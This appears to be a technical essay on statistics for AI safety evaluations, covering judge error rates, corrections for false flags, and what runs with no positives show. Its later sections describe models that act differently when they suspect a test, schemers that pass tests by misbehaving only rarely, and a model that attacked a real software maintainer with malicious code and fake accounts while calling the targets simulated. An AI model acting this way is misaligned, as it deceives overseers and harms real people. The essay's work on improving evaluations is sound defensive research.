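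The total flag rate gives a firm upper limit on a judge's false-flag rate. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* uses this argument for mass testing in Slovakia. It assumes that every positive test was false, calculates an upper limit on the positive rate in each of 79 counties, and takes the lowest as an upper limit on the test's false positive rate. An evaluator could do the same by running a judge on many models and sets of prompts, but the lowest limit would hold only if the judge's false-flag rate was the same across all of them.

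*StepShield* (2026) has newer figures on detecting rogue AI agents. Its best detector, a language model, caught 95.4% of rogue transcripts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. A simpler detector, StaticGuard, caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78%. In the test set, 8.1% of transcripts were rogue, so about 60% of the language model's flags were correct.

Dividing the detection rate by the false-flag rate gives the Bayes factor for a single flag. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, shows how large this factor must be for at least half of flags to be correct. It must be at least 99 at a base rate of 1%, and at least 9,999 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

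| Judge | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Bayes factor per flag | Correct flags at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80% | 0.02% | 4,000 | 29% |
| OpenAI's deception monitor (estimated) | 84% | 0.41% | 206 | 2.0% |
| StepShield's language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 0.17% |
| StaticGuard | 86% | 78% | 1.1 | 0.01% |

False flags can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models received false flags at the same rate, the true reduction in misbehaviour was larger than the reported one. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating reasoning, which could lower the monitor's detection rate and make the improvement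 look larger than it was.

### Subtracting the false flags

If the evaluator knows both error rates, the obvious correction is to subtract the expected false flags and divide by the detection rate. Rogan and Gladen published the exact formula in 1978 for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models as judges:

harm rate = (share of rollouts flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

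In the running example, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 2.8 positives on average, and the formula correctly converts that average back to a rate of 1 in 10,000. But the number of positives varies between runs. Two positives give an estimate of zero and fewer than two give a negative one, so 47% of such runs would give an estimate of zero or less.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles false flags. Every day, a language model labels a random sample of what users saw. If 0.1% of views break a policy, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all positives false and nearly doubles the measured rate, while missing 10% of violations lowers it by only 10%. The team therefore writes its prompts to minimise false flags first, and applies the correction when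 the false-flag rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-flag rate is 71% of the measured rate at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

Pinterest also estimates the labeller's error rates on a sample drawn the same way as the main one, because content that users see often, or that looks risky, may be harder to label. When the measured rate jumps, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential positives to experts before accepting the change as real.

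Other evaluators trust the correction for judge errors less. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them. A program counts the violations it can verify mechanically, and a judge reviews the remaining failures but flags too many of them. The main results are the program's count, as a lower bound, and the uncorrected total. Because the judge's error rates come from a small pilot audit, *ScopeBench* uses the corrected total only to check how much those errors might matter.

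A low detection rate can also distort the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only 18% to 22% of known failure patterns in customer-transaction agents. If such a judge flagged 10% of conversations, the true failure rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's false-flag rate. A detection rate of 20% would leave the running example's thresholds unchanged, but the harm rate needed for an even chance of discovery would rise from 1 in 830 to about 1 in 210.

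### Certifying a model with a noisy judge

The correction gives an estimate but no decision rule. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a rule for certifying that a model is safe enough. Its starting hypothesis, the reverse of H, is that the model fails at least as often as some tolerated rate α. The model is certified only if the data are strong evidence against this hypothesis.

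A judge with detection rate d and false-flag rate f would flag a share a = f + (d − f)α of the outputs of a model exactly at the limit. People label a small calibration set, which contains m₁ failures and m₀ successes, to estimate d and f. The judge then labels N further outputs. To keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model at about 5%, the share flagged must be below

a − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/N + α² d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀]

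The three terms under the square root are the variances from the judge's count, the estimated detection rate and the estimated false-flag rate. With few human labels, the last two terms are large, so the model needs a better result to pass.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues used a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes, it would flag 27.5% of outputs from a model that fails exactly 25% of the time. If 25 of the 100 human-labelled outputs are failures and the judge's error rates are estimated, a model passes only when fewer than 22.1% of its outputs are flagged. The cutoff would be 26.8% if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly. To have an even chance of passing, a model needs a true failure rate of about 17% when the error rates are estimated and about 24% when they are known.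 Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

They also derive when the judge is worth using. In this example it isn't, because the 100 human labels alone would give an even chance of passing at a failure rate of 17.9%, which is slightly better than with the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of successes instead of 10%, using it would help, because the figure with the judge would be 18.9%.

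Tests on two sets of offensive comments and one set of model answers agreed with the theory. The procedure kept false certifications at about 5%, and with good judges it did better than human labels alone. A rival method often did better still. This method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling the two error rates. No practical method matched the results obtained with known error rates.

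The formula breaks down at rates as low as 1 in 10,000, which is far below the tolerated rate of 25%. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 100 labelled rollouts has only a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, so the evaluator usually has no data from which to estimate the detection rate. A judge with a false-flag rate f of 1 in 10,000 would produce no false flags on 100 harmless transcripts 99% of the time. The estimates of f and its variance, f(1 − f)/m₀, would then both be zero, so the formula would treat f as known to be exactly zero even though the evaluator has learned very little about it.

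This mistake makes certification more cautious, because every false flag counts as a real failure. But an evaluator who used the same test to show that a model misbehaves would take a single flag as proof. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision for rare failures and suggest exact limits instead. With no false flags in 100 harmless transcripts, the exact 95% upper limit is about 3%, which allows for about 300 false flags in 10,000 rollouts.

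### Restricting the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using all the human and judge labels. The method first calculates a range for each error rate from the human labels, then finds the best fit within those ranges. This keeps the fit from settling on implausible error rates when there are few human labels.

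On the kinds of data Feng and colleagues used, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with competing methods. A second version, which let the judge's error rates vary with its confidence, reduced it by up to about 30%. The improvement was largest when there were few human labels.

Shen and colleagues also calculate the bias that results when the evaluator fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. This bias doesn't shrink as the data grow. When the failure rate is θ, an error in the false-flag rate biases the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in the detection rate, or 9,999 times as much when θ is 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, in a large run with a detection rate of 80%, assuming a false-flag rate that is too low by 1 in 10,000 raises the estimated failure rate by about 1.25 in 10,000, which is more than the true failure rate.

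Ranges based on few labels can introduce this kind of error. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals with a flat prior. If a judge flags none of 100 harmless transcripts, an interval with equal tails allows false-flag rates from 0.13% to 2.0%. The running example's rate of 0.02% is below that range. The method would therefore attribute at least 13 positives in 10,000 rollouts to false flags, which would hide a signal large enough for a discovery.

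### Lessons from antibody surveys

Epidemiologists had the same problem in 2020, when they began testing people for antibodies to the new coronavirus. In Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. After adjusting for who volunteered, the survey team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases.

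But the test sometimes gave false positives. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the survey in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. The test had been negative for 399 of 401 people known to have no antibodies, so the best estimate was about 17 false positives among the 50. Gelman and Carpenter gave the false positive rate, the detection rate and the infection rate flat priors and fitted all three to the data, much as the On/Off calculation does with an estimated background. The 95% interval for the infection rate among those tested was 0% to 1.8%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds that the posterior has a second peak at zero, which simpler approximations can miss.

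Gelman and Carpenter did not give separate weight to an infection rate of exactly zero, which was not credible because the county had confirmed cases. But Caldwell and Kröninger's method still measures how strong the evidence was. With even prior odds and a flat prior on infection rates up to 5%, it gives a 22% probability that all 50 positives were false.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that the survey team later assembled results for 3,324 people without antibodies, of whom 16 had tested positive. With these additional known negatives, the expected number of false positives in the survey hardly changed, at 16, but the same calculation gives a much lower probability, 0.04%, that all 50 positives were false. That passes the evidence threshold but not the discovery threshold.

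This result assumes that the false positive rate was the same in all the studies that supplied those people. Gelman and Carpenter point out that the data from the 13 studies don't fit a single rate. They therefore used a *hierarchical model*, which gives each study its own rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates how wide that distribution is. This gave a 95% interval of 0.1% to 2.1% for the infection rate. With a weaker prior on how much the error rates could vary, the interval widened to 0% to 16%, because only three studies had measured the detection rate.

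A judge's false-flag rate may vary between sets of prompts in the same way. Suppose the typical rate is 2 in 10,000, but about a third of prompt sets have a rate below 1.2 or above 3.3 in 10,000 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale that Gelman and Carpenter use). Even if the evaluator knew the typical rate and the amount of variation exactly, the threshold for evidence would rise from nine positives to thirteen, and the threshold for a discovery would rise from twelve to more than twenty.

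### A background that nobody modelled

All these methods assume that the calibration set contains the same kinds of false flags as the evaluation. In July 2026, researchers testing language models for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply) described what can happen when this assumption is false.

Researchers compared how often a model misbehaved when it believed it was in real use and when it believed it was under evaluation. For OpenAI's o1, the difference appeared to be 40 percentage points, by far the largest in the project. They then read the transcripts and found a scoring error in one family of scenarios, where the model had to fill in a file that started out empty. The scoring program checked the file after every turn, including the first, when the model had only read it, and recorded a covert violation because the required items were missing. A violation on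 any turn flagged the whole rollout, regardless of what the model did later. Of the 712 affected rollouts, 676 were false positives. After the researchers corrected the program, the difference for o1 was zero.

OpenAI found a similar problem in its tests of GPT-5.5. The model scored 0.868 out of 1 for avoiding hateful content, but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

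Errors like these make the physics method unreliable, because it counts any excess over the expected number of false flags as signal. Suppose a bug adds 8 false flags per 10,000 rollouts to the 2 that the evaluator expects. A harmless model then has the same chance of a "discovery" as a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 rollouts. That chance is 30% with 10,000 rollouts and almost 100% with 100,000. More rollouts make the wrong conclusion more likely because they reduce random variation but leave the bug in place. A larger calibration set won't help if its transcripts come from scenarios without the bug.

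Listing the positives by scenario would have given some warning, because the false violations came from one family of scenarios. But real misbehaviour can also cluster in a few scenarios, so telling them apart requires reading the transcripts.

The same researchers also used a detector of covert action to measure whether models reacted at all to a harmful plan. It flagged a reaction from Claude Opus 4.6 in only 12% of rollouts. A second classifier, which also covered open objections, found a reaction in all 60, and in 88% of them the model had openly objected in its report. The first detector had counted covert actions correctly, but it seemed to miss reactions because it didn't count open objections. The researchers had almost dropped another model, Minimax-M3, from the study for the same reason.

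The second classifier's labels matched one person's hand labels on all 35 transcripts checked, which is a good result for behaviour this common. But only 11 of the 35 showed no reaction, so the classifier's false positive rate could still be as high as 24% (the exact 95% upper limit).

### Reading the positives

An evaluator can check a positive by reading the whole transcript, whereas physicists can judge whether a count was a real decay only from measurements such as its energy and pulse shape. The running example has only a few positives, so reading them all takes very little time compared with running 10,000 rollouts.

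Human review works like a second judge that sees only what the first one flags. If the reader confirms a share g of the false flags and a share c of the correct ones, then

new background = B × g, and new signal = S × c

*Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* used two antibody tests in this way. The first gave a false positive for 0.4% of people without antibodies. One calculation in the survey assumed that the second would wrongly confirm half of these, which still reduced the combined false positive rate to 0.2%.

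The next table applies this to the running example, assuming a reader confirms 90% of correct flags. The thresholds refer to positives the reader has confirmed.

| False flags the reader confirms | Background after review | Confirmed positives for evidence | Confirmed positives for discovery | Harm rate with an even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2 | 9 | 12 | 1 in 830 |
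| 50% | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 in 940 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 2,700 |

A reader who confirms only 5% of the false flags more than doubles the sensitivity. The improvement is small if the reader confirms half of them, partly because the lost true positives then cancel about half of the gain.

The table depends on how often readers wrongly confirm the transcripts that fooled the judge, which are likely to be the hardest ones. Dobi and colleagues report that most of Pinterest's false positives are close to what the policy forbids. A reader who makes a mistake on 1% of ordinary transcripts may make far more on these. People also aren't always more accurate than automated judges. When OpenAI compared its automated fact-checker with human reviewers, they agreed on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that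 the fact-checker tended to find more real errors.

### Blind review and planted cases

A reviewer may be influenced by knowing that all the transcripts come from a worrying new model and that one more confirmed positive would reach the threshold for a discovery. *Blind* review hides which model produced each transcript, what score the judge gave it and how many positives the reviewer has already confirmed.

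Blinding doesn't measure the reader's error rate, but planted cases can. The evaluator takes harmless transcripts that the judge wrongly flagged in the calibration set, mixes them with the new positives and counts how many the reader confirms. Suppose the reader rejects all of 20 planted transcripts. With a flat prior for the share that the reader would wrongly confirm, the thresholds after review become:

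| False-flag rate of the judge | Without review | After review with 20 planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2 in 10,000 | 9 for evidence, 12 for discovery | 3 for evidence, 5 for discovery |
| Estimated from 4 flags in 20,000 | 11 for evidence, 17 for discovery | 4 for evidence, 6 for discovery |

Having a reader check the flagged outputs helps most when the judge's false-flag rate is uncertain. Even if the judge produces twice as many false flags as expected, the reader removes most of them.

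Collecting false flags to plant takes many harmless transcripts, however. A judge that wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 needs about 100,000 of them to produce 20 false flags. The evaluator could collect them faster by lowering the judge's cut-off, but the extra transcripts would look less harmful, so the reader would probably find them easier to reject than false flags at the original cut-off. The evaluator also needs to plant harmful transcripts to check that the reader confirms 90% of correct flags, because otherwise a reader who rejected everything would appear perfect.

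Writing test cases in pairs can improve them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) matches each faulty document with a similar one that has no fault, and scores a judge by its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate on the matched cases. This shows whether a judge or reader responds to the fault or to the general appearance of the case. But the difference between the two rates is a poor measure for rare harms. *StepShield*'s language model would score 90 points and the running example's judge 80, even though a flag from the running example's judge is over 200 times stronger evidence.

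Planted cases measure the judge's errors only on kinds of false flags that the evaluator already has examples of. To find new kinds, whoever reads the flagged transcripts should record why each rejected positive was harmless. If one cause accounts for 30% of the positives, ten positives chosen at random have a 97% chance of including at least one example. The scheming study concluded that reading ten transcripts at the start would have caught both of its worst errors. After correcting the judge for such a cause, the evaluator should rescore every rollout, including those the judge didn't flag, because the correction may change those labels too.

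## What a run with no positives shows

If the judge flags nothing, the evaluator has no transcripts to read and no signal to estimate. They can still report an upper limit on the harm rate, but that limit depends on how likely the test was to catch the behaviour.

### The upper limit from zero

With a signal S and a background B, the probability of no positives is

P(0 | S, B) = e^(−B) × e^(−S)

When a run has no positives, the background contributes the same factor to the likelihood for every value of the signal S, so it cancels in the posterior. With a flat prior, the probability that S is above s is e^(−s), which falls to 10% when s is ln 10, or about 2.3. This 90% limit doesn't depend on the background, so it is the same even if the evaluator has only estimated the background.

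Dividing 2.3 by the number of rollouts and the detection rate gives an upper limit on the harm rate. In the running example, this is 2.3 / (10,000 × 0.8), or about 1 in 3,500. If the judge caught only 20% of harmful rollouts, the limit would be 1 in 870. The false-flag rate no longer affects the result, but any error in the detection rate changes the limit by the same factor.

A run with no positives can also be suspicious if many false flags were expected. A harmless model produces no positives in 13.5% of runs when 2 false flags are expected, but in only one of 22,000 runs when 10 are expected. With 10 expected, the limit on S would still be 2.3, but a broken judge would be a more likely explanation than luck.

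Doctors use a similar limit called the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For 10,000 rollouts and a perfect judge, the rule gives a limit of about 1 in 3,300.

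### Why the prior matters more with no positives

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when nothing has happened. The running example shows how large the differences can be:

| Prior for the signal | 90% limit on S | Limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.3 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Proportional to 1/√S | 1.35 | 1 in 5,900 |
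| Equal weight to each factor of ten, from 1 in a million to 1 in 400 | 0.63 | 1 in 13,000 |

The flat prior gives the most cautious limit but also the highest probability of H. A clean run raises that probability from 50% to 95% with the flat prior, but only to 65% with the last prior in the table, which puts much more weight on rates so low that 10,000 rollouts are unlikely to detect them.

The same paper also warns against using a cautious upper limit in later calculations. *The First Positive* gives a medical example. A test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000 had given no false positives in 13,000 people. If its false positive rate is zero, a positive result is certain to be right. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, a positive result has only a 4.9% chance of being right, and at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance falls to 1.7%. An evaluator who, to be safe, assumed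 the highest plausible false-flag rate could dismiss a harmful output in the same way.

### How far a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur asks how well a clean result distinguishes a harm rate p from a lower rate, usually half of p. If the lower rate is r × p, the likelihood ratio for n clean trials is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A run with no positives on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 against a rate of 1 in 2,000. An evaluator who began with even odds on the two rates would still give the higher one a probability of 44%.

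Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts needed. The table compares each rate with half that rate.

| What a clean result would achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds on the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have under a 5% chance of occurring at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiply the odds on the lower rate by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
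| Multiply the odds on the lower rate by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row shows what the loss-based rule requires, starting from even odds, if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. A clean result from that many prompts can't double the odds against a harm that occurs at a rate below about 1 in 72,000.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. For AdvBench, the factors are:

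| Higher rate | Clean result | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 for the lower rate | 6.8 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.30 for the lower rate | 1.54 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 for the lower rate | 1.95 for the higher rate |

The two are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts, this is about 1 in 750. Below that rate, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. Kaur concludes that the clean result is stronger above that rate, but it outweighs real evidence of danger only for rates between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. At 1 in 100, for example, a clean result and a single harmful output both favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate should have produced about five harmful outputs.

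False flags can change which harm rate a single positive favours. Suppose there are 10,000 rollouts, the detection rate is 80%, and the harm rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. If the judge never makes false flags, one positive favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.3. With 2 expected false flags, one positive favours the lower rate by about the same factor, because false flags alone would usually produce more than one. A run with no positives favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.5 in both cases.

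No number of clean results can show that a model is incapable of producing a harmful output, whereas one harmful output that testers can reproduce is enough to show that it is capable.

### Eight benchmark suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites, using only their sizes and a set of assumed harm rates. Kaur first calculated each suite's chance of detecting that a new model was half as harmful as an old one. If the old model's harm rate was 1 in 100, this chance ranged from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench had a 23% chance. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

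The suites do better at showing that one model's harm rate is low. Seven of the eight have enough prompts that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass cleanly less than 5% of the time. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass AdvBench cleanly 59% of the time and SafetyBench, the largest suite, 12% of the time. After a clean result, the exact 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 1 in 174 for AdvBench and 1 in 701 for SafetyBench.

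These figures are sample sizes and don't measure the quality of the suites. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. A clean result on either would provide little direct evidence about harmful answers.

The prompts also have to resemble what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmark prompts are unlike those attackers send. A limit on the harm rate measured with one mix of prompts applies to another mix only if the evaluator has reason to think the two harm rates are similar.

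### What the sample sizes assume

Kaur compares the harm rate, p, with half that rate. Comparing p with zero, as physicists do, would halve the numbers of prompts in the three rows about odds, and comparing it with 90% of p would multiply them by five. The row about a 5% chance would stay the same because it depends only on p. With any of these comparisons, a harm rate ten times lower still needs ten times as many prompts.

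The same clean run can look like strong or weak evidence depending on which hypotheses are compared. In the running example, it favours H over the flat prior by a factor of 20, but it favours a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 by a factor of only 1.5. An evaluator worried about rates near 1 in 10,000 should use the second figure.

The formulas assume that trials are independent. If harmful results cluster, a run with no positives is more likely at the same average harm rate. The formulas also assume a fixed scoring rule. A judge that also counted milder forms of the behaviour would record more positives, so a run with none would be stronger evidence, but the evaluator would then need to know how often the mild form leads to the severe one.

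The ceiling of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about cost. Angell and colleagues sampled over 3 million answers per model, though to only 313 requests. Kaur's impossibility result also doesn't cover their importance sampling, which draws answers from a more harmful model instead of sampling the tested model until a harmful answer appears.

### Positive controls

A clean result is informative only if the test would probably have caught the behaviour. To measure that probability, Kaur recommends testing a *positive control*, a model that the evaluator knows can show the behaviour. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur, they almost never report how often their tests catch these models.

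Let q₁ be the probability that a test finds harm in a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. Each independent clean result favours the acceptable model by a factor of

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

If a team of expert testers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt favours the model being acceptable by a factor of 9. Equally strong evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, if dangerous models respond harmfully at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and acceptable ones at half that rate. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor from one failed attempt is only 1.5. Developers who publish an attack success rate report only q₁, the success rate against dangerous models, which is 90% in both cases and so doesn't distinguish them. Kaur also stresses that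 a team that adapts each prompt to the last answer has completed one trial, however many prompts it sends.

The number of controls limits how much a clean result can show. Suppose a test catches all of n controls. With a flat prior for its miss rate, the probability that it misses the next dangerous model is 1/(n + 2), so a clean result can favour safety by a factor of at most n + 2. When Williams and colleagues applied their search for new misbehaviour to GPT-5.1, it found the one known case, calculator hacking. That single success gives a factor of at most 3. A factor of 20 would require eighteen controls without a miss.

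This calculation treats the controls as typical of the dangerous models that developers might produce by accident. A model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident, especially if the accidental one behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

### Models that react to tests

Evaluators can't assume that a language model behaves dangerously at the same rate outside a test as in one. Physicists can apply a half-life measured in a detector to germanium anywhere, because a germanium nucleus decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it.

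*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows why. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in one artificial environment, so the drop may be different elsewhere. If a model's suspicion that it was being tested also made a rare harm five times less likely, an upper limit of 1 in 3,500 from a test would mean a limit of about 1 in 700 in real use.

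*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how models' own values bias their answers, and found that a note describing the task as an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models shown.

Suspicion of being tested doesn't always make a model more careful. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of ability than when it mentioned a test of safety. A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills. The model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, while describing its targets as simulated.

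Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident safely in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

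A later model, Opus 5.5, attacked much less in the same setting. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected more often that its alignment was being tested, a suspicion that generally led models to hold back. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Removing rollouts in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a harmless programming habit more often in situations that resembled tests. After they removed all detected mentions of testing from the models' reasoning, one model still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in those situations, and a smaller model used it 65 points more often.

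### The case against clean results as proof of safety

The concern is greatest for a model that is scheming, because it has a reason to behave well in tests. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that searching for bad behaviour might expose a scheming model but can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that a model is scheming and wants only about a 1% chance of releasing a schemer. The tests would then need to provide a Bayes factor of about 20 against scheming. Redwood Research considers a factor of 2 plausible and a factor of 10 very hard to reach.

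In this argument, a schemer could pass in two ways. It could misbehave only in situations too detailed for testers to fake, such as a session of at least a million tokens (words or pieces of words) that includes research a company did after the model's release. Or it could misbehave on a small, arbitrary share of inputs, which works even if it can't recognise a test. With 10,000 test rollouts and 10 million uses after release, a model that misbehaves once in a million would have a 99% chance of passing the test and would almost certainly misbehave after release. The second strategy fails if the model would get only a few chances to do serious damage.

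Repeating the test can't remove this uncertainty. Redwood Research gives the example of a method with a 90% chance of being right about a model, which gives a Bayes factor of 9. Kaur's expert team has the same factor, and two independent attempts would give 81. But if a model passes because it behaves well in every test, a second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first.

The physics calculation can include this possibility. If a share h of harmful models never misbehave in tests, and the rest have a probability m of passing cleanly, the Bayes factor in favour of H is

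1 / [h + (1 − h) × m]

In the running example, m is 0.05 with the flat prior.

| Share of harmful models that never misbehave in tests | Bayes factor, 10,000 rollouts | Bayes factor, unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | no limit |
| 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |

The disagreement is therefore mainly about h, which no number of ordinary rollouts can measure. Redwood Research's factor of 2 amounts to thinking that about half of schemers would pass any such test.

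Testers can search harder for inputs that make the model misbehave, but finding them is weak evidence of scheming, because almost any current model will misbehave if the inputs are optimised enough. Models also make strange mistakes, so a security flaw in code that a model wrote could be sabotage or an accident.

### Realistic tests and measured null results

Evaluators can respond by making tests harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company's internal coding assistant and gave models chances to sabotage safety research. They first checked the simulation on ordinary coding tasks by asking models to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

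None of the four models tested had a confirmed case of sabotage. The automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged every one they checked to be a false positive. The lack of confirmed cases also made the grader hard to tune. Without a measured detection rate, an evaluator can't convert such a result into an upper limit on the rate of sabotage. Two of the models often refused the safety research tasks. A model that openly refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it covertly, so rollouts with such refusals shouldn't count towards the exposure.

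The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, mainly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also finds that suspicion depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario looks. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, uses this idea but can't cover dangerous situations that haven't occurred.

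Another reply is to vary what the model believes about being tested and measure the effect. The researchers who found the scoring error in o1's scheming results did this with several models. Models mentioned the possibility of a test in 60% to 87% of rollouts when a memo said their actions would be logged and reviewed. They did so in 0% to 40% of rollouts with an ordinary-looking note, though with only ten rollouts per model. After correcting the error, the researchers found no significant difference in scheming between models told they were under evaluation and models told they were in real use. This comparison didn't depend on whether models mentioned suspecting a test, because the researchers changed what the models were told.

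This is evidence against a large effect in those models, but newer models can react differently, as Fable 5.2 did. The comparison also needs far more rollouts when the behaviour is rare. An evaluator would need about 370,000 rollouts under each condition to have an 80% chance of noticing that suspicion halves a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, by the same calculation that gives 3,700 prompts per model at a rate of 1 in 100.

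Developers could at least report the effect of evaluation awareness on more common behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's safety report for Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The safety report gives little information about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

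Misbehaviour in a test is easier to interpret than its absence. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that the situation is simulated, since Mythos 5 said the same about real people. Evaluators can also keep looking for misbehaviour after release, when the inputs are real. That requires monitoring what models do, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.
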